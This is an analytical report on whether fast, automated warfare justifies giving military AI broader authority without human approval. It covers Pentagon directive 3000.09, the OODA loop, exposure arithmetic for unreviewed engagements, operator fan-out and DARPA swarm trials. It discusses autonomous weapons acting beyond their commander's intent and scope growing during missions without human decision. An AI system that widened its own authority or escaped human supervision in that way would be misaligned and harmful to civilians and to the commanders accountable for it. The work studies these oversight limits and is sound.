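# Does Machine-Speed Warfare Require Broader Authority for Military AI?

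## What is the argument that faster enemies require broader authority for military AI?

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which computers detect, choose and attack targets faster than a person can follow. Some strategists argue that a military facing such an enemy must let its own AI systems do more without human approval, because a system that waits for approval will lose. The Pentagon added a version of this argument to official US doctrine in April 2026, when it revised its publication on how its forces pick targets. According to the revised text, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". (The joint force is the US services fighting together.) The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and reported the sentence in June, in a story that NDTV carried.

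The wording is guarded. The drafters wrote "may", and in the same publication they warned against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

### How armed forces delegate

Delegated authority is a commander's permission to make certain decisions without asking again, while the commander stays responsible. Armies delegated long before they had computers. In a 2012 manual, quoted in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, the US Army reasoned that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or can keep up with the number of them. A subordinate on the spot often understands the situation better and can seize a chance before it passes.

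Standing authority is permission that holds for a period or a class of situations. For example, a gun crew that may fire at any missile heading for its ship has standing authority, while a sniper who must radio for permission before every shot does not.

Commanders limit such permission in several ways, including rules of engagement, which are orders that fix when, where and against whom a unit may use force. A patrol ship's rules might allow the captain to fire on a boat that has opened fire, but require a call to headquarters before firing on one that has only come too close.

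Air defence has an extra control, the weapons control status, which sets how freely units may fire. Under "hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, under "tight" only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. If an unknown aircraft approaches a missile battery, the crew must wait to identify it under "tight" but may shoot under "free", even with the same radar picture. In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air-defence commander may delegate authority over this setting to the tactical level, close to the units that fire.

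Commander's intent states the result a commander wants and leaves the method to subordinates. In 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant sent William Sherman deep into the South, knowing he would lose contact with him. According to Armchair General, a military-history magazine, this did not trouble Grant because Sherman was capable and understood the effect Grant wanted. The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, its name for this way of leading, still uses Grant's orders as a teaching example. *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, published by The Strategy Bridge, quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's 1858 rule that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out alone.

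Rules of engagement and weapons control statuses set which actions a unit may take. A statement of intent, like the one Grant gave, sets the result and leaves the subordinate to choose the actions. Most units work under all of these at once. The argument about military AI is over how far the instructions given to machines should shift from the first kind towards the second.

### The OODA loop and the human's place in it

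John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, known as the OODA loop. On a ship under missile attack, the radar picks up a fast object (observe). The crew or its software works out that the object is a missile heading for the ship (orient). A person or a machine chooses to fire an interceptor (decide), and the launcher fires it (act). The radar then checks for a hit, and the loop starts again. Boyd thought that a fighter who got through this loop faster than his opponent would keep changing the situation, so that the opponent's decisions would be based on a situation that no longer existed.

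Much of the debate concerns a person's role in that loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an action in time. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes three similar categories from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, then disputes them.

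Someone who is "on" the loop by design can be "out" of it in practice if an attack is too fast for them to intervene. The crew of a warship with Aegis, a US Navy air-defence system, can switch it to an automatic mode and watch it work, ready to step in. The Cove's contributor notes that these crews know they may be too slow to interrupt an engagement, so they take great care over the settings before they switch the mode on.

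The same writer rejects the phrase "out of the loop," arguing that people always set the conditions under which a weapon acts. Even with a land mine, one person chose the weight that triggers it and another chose where to bury it. He proposes "human starts the loop" instead. His modern examples include smart sea mines and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that users program before launch to fly to an area and hunt for specified targets by their electromagnetic signals.

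### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US military instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

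In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, described to Schneider two weapons that are classified differently. The first is a missile that a pilot launches at an enemy radar he believes is ahead. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human control after launch. Horowitz calls this weapon semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. The second is a drone that flies to an area and runs camera images through a classifier until it recognises a Russian tank, which it then attacks. The drone is autonomous under the directive's definition because the human chose only a place and a type of target.

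Nobody can call back either weapon. The directive's categories therefore do not exactly match "in," "on" and "out of the loop," and people who use different sets of terms often misunderstand each other. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's effort to put AI into them.

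The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, has pointed out that the Pentagon left "appropriate levels" undefined. The directive has no general rule that a human must be in the loop. It permits autonomous weapons, though most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. These systems may select and engage only equipment, not people. An autonomous weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop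 or ask an operator before continuing.

Officials have described Directive 3000.09 in stronger terms than its text supports. One told NOTUS for its 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz explained to Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields these weapons, while separate guidance on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, governs human involvement in the decision to attack. The directive's wording may soon change, because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering a rewrite, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

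### The argument in five premises

The best-known early statement of the case is "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* by John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition. According to the defence-technology news outlet C4ISRNET (2017), they imagined swarms of autonomous weapons that fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and that make decisions in real time without people. In a later article, Husain and Allen expected that people would no longer take part in most of the decisions that war has traditionally required. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, joined Husain and Allen on the essay collection *Hyperwar*, and discussed the role of autonomous systems in future war on a Modern War Institute podcast in 2019.

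Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Adversaries are automating the OODA loop.
2. The side with the faster loop wins.
3. Human approval is the slowest step in the loop.
4. Commanders must therefore give approval in advance, as standing authority.
5. Rules written in advance cannot foresee enough, so the authority must be broad and must take the form of objectives.

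The word "broad" appears only in the last line. Someone could accept the first four premises and still hold that a ship's gun should have only narrow standing authority, to shoot down missiles near that ship for one night. The fifth premise extends the argument from how fast a machine acts to how long it may act and how much it may do. How much an objection weakens the argument therefore depends on which premise it challenges.

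The argument assumes that adversaries are automating their armed forces. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, begins with the firm claim that adversaries are moving to machine speed faster than the United States, but later says only that they "may not accept" the limit that human decisions impose. Critics call the premise guesswork. *On War and Hyperwar*, from the University of Denver's Korbel School, says that discussion of future battlefields is too often full of speculation inspired by science fiction. Another objection is that rivals may be automating partly in response to American plans, in which case broader authority for American military AI would speed up the danger it is meant to meet.

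Boyd claimed that the side with the faster decision loop wins, and Allen urged US leaders to accept this. In a 2021 talk summarised by NSI, a research consultancy, Allen and Husain predicted that the time needed to complete a loop would fall almost to zero, and Allen wanted moving through it quickly to be critical to American strategy. The objection is that wars also depend on numbers, supplies, geography and political aims, and that a side which decides quickly but wrongly only makes its mistakes sooner. The Cipher Brief's contributor makes a narrower claim than Allen, about a specific class of decisions in which the gap in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and leaves planning, intelligence analysis and logistics to people.

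When the other steps in a decision loop are fast, nearly all the remaining delay comes from human approval. In an invented example, machines need 3 seconds in all to observe, orient and act, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve, so the loop takes 33 seconds. Machines ten times as fast would cut it to 30.3 seconds, a gain of about 8 per cent. Removing the approval step would cut it to 3 seconds, even with the old machines.

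One objection is that many attacks leave enough time for human approval. The Cove's contributor, who favours autonomy for urgent defence, says that operators of ordinary drone strikes have minutes or hours to decide, and that a human in the loop is the only acceptable arrangement there. Another objection is that approval is worth the seconds it takes because reviewers catch errors. The Cipher Brief's contributor agrees that they sometimes do, but argues that redoing the machine's work loses much of the benefit of having it, while reviewers who don't redo it can only check whether the answer looks roughly right.

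"Human starts the loop" means that a person gives approval in advance. Aegis crews already set the conditions for engagement before a deployment, and a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf needs different settings from one far out in the Pacific. Opponents of this premise argue that a commander cannot foresee everything. An allied aircraft may stray into the area, or a ceasefire may begin an hour after launch, and if nobody can withdraw the permission in time, the result is friendly fire or an escalation that no leader chose. The Cipher Brief's contributor also mentions an alternative to advance approval, which is to slow the system or narrow its task until a person can review what it does, and concedes that the evidence needed to trust most of these systems does not yet exist.

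The last premise, that the authority must be broad, rests on the reasoning behind mission command. If nobody can write an order that covers every surprise, a commander should state the intended result and let the subordinate decide how to achieve it, as Grant did with Sherman. Objectors answer that Grant knew Sherman, and that a commander does not know a piece of software in a comparable way. They add that testers have the least evidence of how a machine will behave in surprising situations. A further objection is that objectives are acceptable only with limits on time, area, means and amount, and with a point at which the system stops. Even some supporters of autonomy do not go as far as calling for broad authority. The Cove's contributor wants weapons that can fight without supervision after launch, but he would handle unforeseen situations by continuing to refine the settings that people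 give the weapons beforehand.

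## How does the speed of a decision differ from how long and how widely a machine may act?

A commander who authorizes a machine to act on its own has to set its tempo, persistence and scope. Tempo is how quickly the system goes from detecting something to acting on it, and how often it does so. Persistence is how long the system may keep acting without new human approval. Scope is the range of targets, places, means and decisions that the authorization covers. Advocates of broader authority cite the enemy's tempo as a reason to give machines more persistence and scope.

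With the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships at close range, a navy can speed up the decision to fire without letting the machine act for longer or over a wider area. Normally an operator identifies an incoming missile or plane, targets it and fires. Horowitz (2016) explained in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that if there are too many threats for that, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires. The operator can stop it with an override switch.

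Switching the gun to automatic makes it faster, but does not by itself extend how long or how widely it may act. The gun still fires only at threats close to the ship, and the crew can switch the mode off when the attack ends. A captain who left the gun in automatic mode for a week would increase its persistence but not its speed. A navy that connected the same software to long-range missiles, and let it fire at any unidentified aircraft within 200 kilometres, would increase its scope.

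A machine's permission sets how long and how widely it may act, and the machine may be capable of much more. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to Tan, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether it attacks.

### Four systems compared

The table compares two real weapons with two hypothetical systems, a group of drones ordered to clear an area and an AI agent that proposes a military campaign.

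| System | Tempo | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Fast: seconds from detection to firing | Brief: minutes, during an attack | Narrow: incoming missiles and aircraft near one ship |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars | Slow: a long search, then one attack | Long: hours | Narrow: certain radars in a chosen area |
| Drone group told to clear an area | Slow: a few attacks an hour | Long: days | Wide: many kinds of target across a district |
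| AI planning agent | Slow: hours for each plan | Until a commander reviews the plan | Very wide: targets, forces and timing across a campaign |

A person launches the Harpy, a weapon from the early 1990s, without choosing a particular radar or knowing exactly when or where it will strike. Horowitz acknowledged that it would destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base, but he thought it less troubling than many autonomous weapons because it does not run a complicated algorithm that would make it unpredictable. He worried more about hypothetical cruise missiles that could loiter for days instead of hours and travel the world looking for particular people or ships. Such a missile would have much more persistence and scope than a Harpy without needing to react any faster.

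A drone group clearing an area has to do much more to distinguish targets than a Harpy does, because a radar can be identified by its signal, while an enemy fighter may look like a farmer. Horowitz expected drones that patrol for insurgents to be much harder to control than an autonomous ship or aircraft confined to a small area in a clear war zone.

Scope can also grow during a mission without anyone deciding to widen it. Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on one formation, and Pentagon policy does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If they may, permission to attack a known group has become permission to search for a type of vehicle.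 The delay between approval and attack causes this problem, and faster drones would have reduced it.

The planning agent is slow and fires no weapons, but its choices have the widest effects. Scale AI, a technology company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". Tan finds it unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's classification, which describes weapons. How much authority such a system has depends largely on what "execute" includes. If the agent only proposes a plan, a commander can take a day to read it and change it. If the agent also issues the orders, a single approval might cover hundreds of strikes.

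In 2016 Horowitz knew of no autonomous system for planning operations, even in research and development. In his 2026 interview with Schneider he described the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines information about enemy forces for senior American commanders and may give them increasingly specific recommendations. Although a person makes the decisions, Horowitz told Schneider that he worried less about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who trust such tools too much. On that view, a slow system with wide reach can be more dangerous than a fast system with a narrow task.

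### A simple measure of exposure

A rough calculation shows why persistence can matter more than tempo. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any real weapon.

Unreviewed engagements = rate × duration

Expected errors = unreviewed engagements × error rate

An engagement here is one attack on one target, and it is unreviewed if no person approved that attack. A gun that makes 6 engagements a minute for 3 minutes makes 18, while a drone group that makes 2 an hour for 72 hours makes 144. If each system gets 1 per cent of its engagements wrong, the expected number of errors is 0.18 for the gun and 1.44 for the drone group. The drone group's figure is eight times as large because it operates for 1,440 times as long, even though the gun attacks 180 times as fast.

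If errors are independent, the same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance of at least one mistake for the gun and about a 76 per cent chance for the drone group.

Using the same error rate for both systems understates the drones' likely errors. The gun targets fast objects approaching a ship, usually over open water, while the drones have to distinguish many kinds of people and vehicles. If the drones' error rate were 3 per cent, the expected number of errors would be 4.32, 24 times as many as for the gun. Wider scope therefore increases exposure by raising the error rate, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

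The calculation also leaves out how serious each error is. One interceptor fired at an airliner could kill more people than several mistaken drone strikes on empty trucks. The calculation fits the planning agent badly too, because one bad plan counts as a single error however many strikes it contains.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest one, and dropping it can make the fast gun look worse. Suppose a software fault makes every engagement wrong. The gun could make 18 mistakes in three minutes, before its crew understood what was happening. The drones would make 2 if a supervisor noticed and stopped them after an hour, and all 144 if nobody could stop them. High tempo leaves a person less time to catch a fault, and long operation without supervision gives the fault more time to do damage.

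The drones, the slower system, are also easier to review. At 2 engagements an hour, an operator has half an hour on average to consider each attack, compared with ten seconds for the gun. That is enough time for a person to approve every drone attack, so an army that wants to skip approval for three days must justify it on grounds other than speed.

### How other classifications fit

Several existing classifications separate some of these settings, although none matches them exactly. Scharre (2015) argued in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the relationship between the machine and its human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it takes over. A land mine and a toaster both work by simple switches and run without human help once someone has set them, but they automate very different decisions.

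Scharre's first dimension, the human-machine relationship, describes whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. It is close to persistence, although it does not measure time, and his type of decision is close to scope. Tempo is not one of his dimensions. His complexity dimension matches none of the three settings, because a commander can give a sophisticated machine a small task. Scharre likewise wrote that more sophisticated reasoning does not necessarily mean handing more tasks to the machine, and he concluded that "full autonomy" is meaningless unless the speaker names the task.

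Horowitz instead sorted autonomous weapons into three levels. A munition, such as the Harpy, is a single weapon that finds its target. A platform is a ship, aircraft or similar system that chooses targets and fires munitions at them, and he thought the Phalanx arguably belonged here. An operational system would plan and direct a battle, possibly giving orders to both people and robots. The levels mostly follow scope, since each can make a wider range of decisions than the one below. They do not follow persistence, because the Phalanx is a level above the Harpy, yet its automatic mode may run for minutes while the Harpy searches for hours.

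The limits most closely related to how long and how widely a machine may act come from a joint study by SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends controls on the type of target, the area and time of operation, and the weapon's effects, along with a way for it to shut down safely. It also recommends controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and on how people supervise the weapon.

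Boulanin and colleagues reasoned that a weapon becomes less predictable the longer it operates, because the battlefield changes. Civilians may walk into the area, or soldiers may surrender. A weapon that runs for longer therefore needs a narrower set of targets, tighter limits on where it can go and better fail-safes. Commanders can set persistence and scope separately, but Boulanin and colleagues argued that when one goes up, the other should usually come down. The drone group in the table has both long persistence and wide scope, so their reasoning counts most against systems like it.

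In 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt binding rules limiting the types of target autonomous weapons may attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their use. A limit on scale matters even when duration is limited, because a weapon with enough ammunition may do great damage in a short time. The ICRC also wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Its proposals set no limit on how fast a weapon may react. They affect speed only by requiring that a person be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

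The ICRC (2026) has since put forward the same kinds of limits for a new treaty, but they remain proposals. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed in 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

### What an enemy's speed justifies

An enemy's speed is a direct reason for a faster tempo of decisions. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to approve an interceptor, the crew must let the computer fire or accept the hit. But the missile's speed is not a reason to leave the computer in charge after the attack or to let it fire at anything except missiles. An argument for more persistence or scope needs further premises.

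One such premise is that links can be lost. If an enemy jams the radio, a drone must either stop or carry on without approval. This is a reason for persistence, but it may justify very little. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones can continue to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. A submarine drone that cannot communicate for a week needs far more persistence, even if every ship it meets is slow.

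Losing the communications link also does not settle what a machine may attack. In 2015 Scharre judged that an aircraft without communications could already strike fixed targets that people had programmed in advance, but that strikes on targets it came across by chance would require a human in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues saw a reason to restrict the weapon more tightly, for example in its types of target, because jamming might leave the operator unable to step in.

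The number of targets is another argument for broader authority, and it is also separate from speed. A hundred slow drones can overwhelm one operator who has to approve every shot. That may justify letting one approval cover many targets, but it does not by itself justify adding new kinds of target or letting the machine keep acting for days after the attack.

The case for giving a machine a wider choice of targets and methods usually rests on a third premise, that situations will arise which nobody foresaw when writing the orders. A commander might face that problem in a slow guerrilla war but not in a very fast missile attack, where the threat is familiar and only the time is short. The Pentagon's push to adopt AI raises the question of scope more than that of reaction time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, identifies the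 most urgent issue as the spread of modern AI into a wider set of military uses than the older, more bounded autonomous systems had. The group has a stake in that diagnosis because it wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, but the shift it describes is one of scope.

Defenders of broader authority can reply that speed and persistence are harder to separate in practice. If an attack may come without warning, a crew may have no time to switch the gun to automatic mode, so it has to stay in that mode all month. This is a good reply for a ship in a dangerous sea, but it assumes that attacks come without warning as well as at high speed, and it does not require wider scope. If two three-minute attacks came in that month, the gun in the illustration would make 36 engagements against them. The greater danger would come from everything else that flew past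 during the month, which is a reason to keep the target settings strict.

Deciding faster reduces the area over which a defender must act. This weakens another possible argument for broader authority, that a fast enemy forces a defender to start earlier and so act over a larger area. If a missile flies one kilometre a second, a system that needs 30 seconds to decide must begin when the missile is 30 kilometres away, leaving aside the interceptor's own flight time. A system that needs 3 seconds can wait until the missile is 3 kilometres away and use the extra time to check what it is looking at.

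Boulanin and colleagues considered a ship facing many incoming missiles at machine speed. They accepted that a person cannot properly supervise such an engagement, and concluded that stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings must compensate. By that reasoning, a navy that speeds up a ship's defences should at the same time narrow the list of targets and the area in which they may operate.

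## Why can a human not approve every action of a missile defence or a drone swarm?

To approve every shot, a person needs time to look at each target, enough attention for every machine and a working link to all of them. A fast missile leaves too little time, a large swarm requires too much attention, and jamming can cut the link. Each problem has its own remedies. Extra operators would help with a swarm but would not help a ship that has to fire within 15 seconds.

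### How much time a missile leaves

A ship's radar cannot see over the horizon. The distance at which it first sees a low-flying missile depends on the height of both:

Distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 3 metres from at most about 25 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 29 seconds at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

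The crew can use only part of this time, because the interceptor also has to fly to the missile. Suppose a hypothetical ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second, its captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and its software needs 8 seconds to track and identify the missile.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the ship after | 83 s | 29 s |
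| Comes within 5 km after | 67 s | 24 s |
| Latest moment to launch the interceptor | 58 s | 15 s |
| Time left for a person to decide | 50 s | 7 s |

A trained operator can approve one interceptor within 50 seconds, but not enough interceptors for a large attack. If each approval takes 10 seconds, one operator can approve interceptors for five missiles that arrive together, and the approval for a sixth comes too late.

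The captain may also want time to see whether the first interceptor missed and then fire another. If checking the result takes 5 seconds, the operator has about 30 seconds against the slower missile instead of 50. Against the faster missile there is no time for a second shot, even if the computer fires the moment the radar detects it. The Cove's contributor adds that an operator who simply accepts the machine's recommendation still slows the response.

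A ship's crew can gain time by detecting missiles further away. If an aircraft with a radar spotted the faster missile at 100 kilometres and passed the track to the ship, the operator would have about 95 seconds instead of 7. So the case for automatic fire depends on the radar as well as the missile, and a navy can weaken it by buying better warning systems.

### Why faster analysis makes approval look slow

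Attacks on land usually take minutes, but even there human approval takes up most of the time once software speeds up the other steps. Suppose a headquarters needs 600 seconds to gather and analyse information about a target, 120 seconds to approve the attack and 60 seconds to carry it out. Approval takes 15 per cent of the 780-second total. If software cuts the first step to 6 seconds, the total falls to 186 seconds and approval takes 65 per cent of it.

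Under Amdahl's law in computer science, speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. Even if analysis took no time, the loop would still take 180 seconds. Halving the approval time would save a minute.

Software companies and armed forces are trying to speed up the analysis step. In June 2026, Tucker (2026) reported on a tool for this in the Defense One article *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. The tool would shorten the 600-second step but not the 120-second step. If it works as its backers hope, the people who approve attacks will face more proposals and more pressure to answer them quickly.

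Human approval can take up most of a loop without making it too slow. If a rocket launcher fires and drives away after five minutes, the 780-second loop misses it, but the 186-second loop catches it even with human approval. Removing approval would cut the loop to 66 seconds, which would make no difference against this launcher but would matter against one that leaves after two minutes. A commander who wants to drop the approval step therefore needs to know how long the targets stay in place.

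Human approval may also take longer when a machine does the analysis. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examined a proposal to use AI to detect nuclear missile launches. Less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact, and advocates hope that faster detection would give leaders more of that time to think. The three doubt this. A system with an excellent average record may still be wrong on the one occasion that matters, it may make errors that no person would make, and its users often cannot see why it reached its answer. Leaders would therefore have to check the warning before acting on it, which could use up the time saved.

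The same effect would apply to the example above. If the officer who approves the attack has to spend 300 seconds reconstructing what the software did in 6, the loop takes 486 seconds and about half of the time saved is lost.

### How many machines one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, linked it to neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully while its operator ignores it. If a drone works alone for 105 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, its full cycle lasts 120 seconds. The operator can spend the 105 free seconds on other drones, at 15 seconds each:

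Fan-out = (time alone + attention time) ÷ attention time = (time alone ÷ attention time) + 1

(105 ÷ 15) + 1 = 8

One operator can therefore manage 8 drones, and 100 drones need 13 operators.

That number is the best case, in which the drones need help exactly one after another, the operator switches between them instantly, and nobody rests. If the operator needs 5 seconds after each switch to work out what is happening, each drone takes up 20 seconds of his cycle. Fan-out then falls to 6, and 100 drones need 17 operators.

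The time drones spend waiting for a person can matter even more. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included this time when they simulated operators in charge of several drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation and were slow to notice that a drone needed them. In a highly automated design, where the system acts unless the operator objects, waiting still cut capacity by 36 per cent. If those reductions carried over to the example, fan-out would fall from 8 to 5 in the automated design and to 2 in the worst case.

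Operators who distrust their drones can also control fewer of them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator believes it can. It finds that the robot's ability sets only an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, and that older models often overestimate the fan-out people achieve. If a nervous operator checks each drone after 45 seconds even though it could work alone for 105, fan-out drops from 8 to 4.

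Approving shots also strains operators because the requests tend to come in bursts. If 100 drones reach an area together and each finds a target within the same minute, an operator who needs 20 seconds to review each attack can review only 3 in that minute. The army would need 34 operators to review them all, but almost none during the hour before.

The limit on operators' attention is therefore partly a matter of cost. An army could pay for 34 operators if it considered approval of every attack important enough, but more operators would not give a navy time to approve its response to a missile that arrives in 29 seconds. The argument against paying for the operators is that a force that needs a person for every few drones loses much of the cost advantage that made the drones attractive.

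### One commander and a hundred robots

The best public evidence on one person in charge of a large swarm comes from the OFFSET programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent flying drones and small wheeled robots into mock towns on US Army training grounds to search buildings and look for a high-value target. One team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), though it had only 183 by the final exercise.

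Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of that team's two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were above the overload threshold. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams, Hamell and Walker answered the question in their title with "Yes!"

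Workload was higher in busy periods than the average suggests. On 16 November, with visitors watching, one commander had to launch as many vehicles as possible and keep them moving. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. The longest continuous overload came later that morning, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, more than twice as long as the flight of the slower missile in the earlier example.

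Several features of the trial limit what it can prove about combat. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. They had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and revived "knocked-out" drones. On the main test days the commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and the rest of the swarm was simulated. The two commanders worked together in the largest deployment, which had 140 physical vehicles.

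The trial showed that one trained person can direct about 100 robots. Its most important limit is that it did not establish whether that person could also judge 100 attacks. Printed tags that the cameras could easily read stood in for enemies and civilians. The robots identified a hostile by looking up its tag and neutralised it with a Bluetooth signal, so no commander had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer.

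IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported the 3 per cent figure and said the operators felt overwhelmed only for brief periods. But the figure is based on the algorithm's estimates of workload, and on the busiest day the commander's own ratings were often lower than the algorithm's.

### Commanding groups instead of drones

The OFFSET commanders could manage so many vehicles because they rarely gave orders to individual ones. They chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and marked where it should happen. A program called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras and sent them. Commanders could still choose specific vehicles themselves, but this took longer and raised their workload.

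Before each mission the team wrote a plan divided by phase and area. The commander signalled the start of each phase once conditions looked right. On 16 November the opening wave launched under a plan with eight tactics, and later that morning the commander issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty vehicles.

Fan-out is now the number of groups one operator can manage. If 100 drones fly in ten groups of ten, and each group needs no more attention than a single drone did, one operator can manage 8 groups and the force needs 2 operators instead of 13. A group will probably need more attention than one drone. If it needs 30 seconds of attention after every 105 seconds on its own, one operator can manage 4 groups and the force needs 3 operators, still far fewer than 13.

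The person in charge knows less about each drone as a swarm grows, and losses make this worse. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and asked what colour it was. Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew by 2 drones from one clip to the next, but dropped when it grew by 8 or more. After the swarm shrank slightly, volunteers still reported a higher workload than its new size would explain.

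The volunteers were members of the public watching short videos, and a real system would flag a missing drone automatically. Still, the results give reason to distrust any fixed number of drones per operator, since enemy fire and reinforcements change a swarm's size abruptly. Hunt and colleagues add that a universal figure is impractical because the manageable number varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

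Another OFFSET team set out to show that a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in the field (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). That figure and the figure of 100 from Adams and her co-authors come from exercises that the US government organised, but each system's own developers reported the results.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to send out drones in groups, usually of three and at most eight, with a crew of three people. The report relied on the soldiers and the company, and nobody has published an independent measurement. Chinese state television claimed in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones. That claim is unverified, and "supervise" may mean only that the soldier launched them and watched a screen. The combat figures reported from Ukraine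 are far smaller than those from exercises and broadcasts, which suggests that controlling many drones is much easier when nobody is shooting or jamming.

### What happens when the link fails

A person cannot approve an attack they cannot see. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that carry a drone's video to its pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of Russian jamming.

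Links also fail without enemy interference. The OFFSET vehicles used a mobile-phone network that needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so they regularly lost contact behind buildings. On 17 November 2021 the network failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half, and each time it was restarted, all the vehicles had to be restarted too. No vehicles went out in the early part of that shift, yet its estimated average workload was one of the two highest at the training ground.

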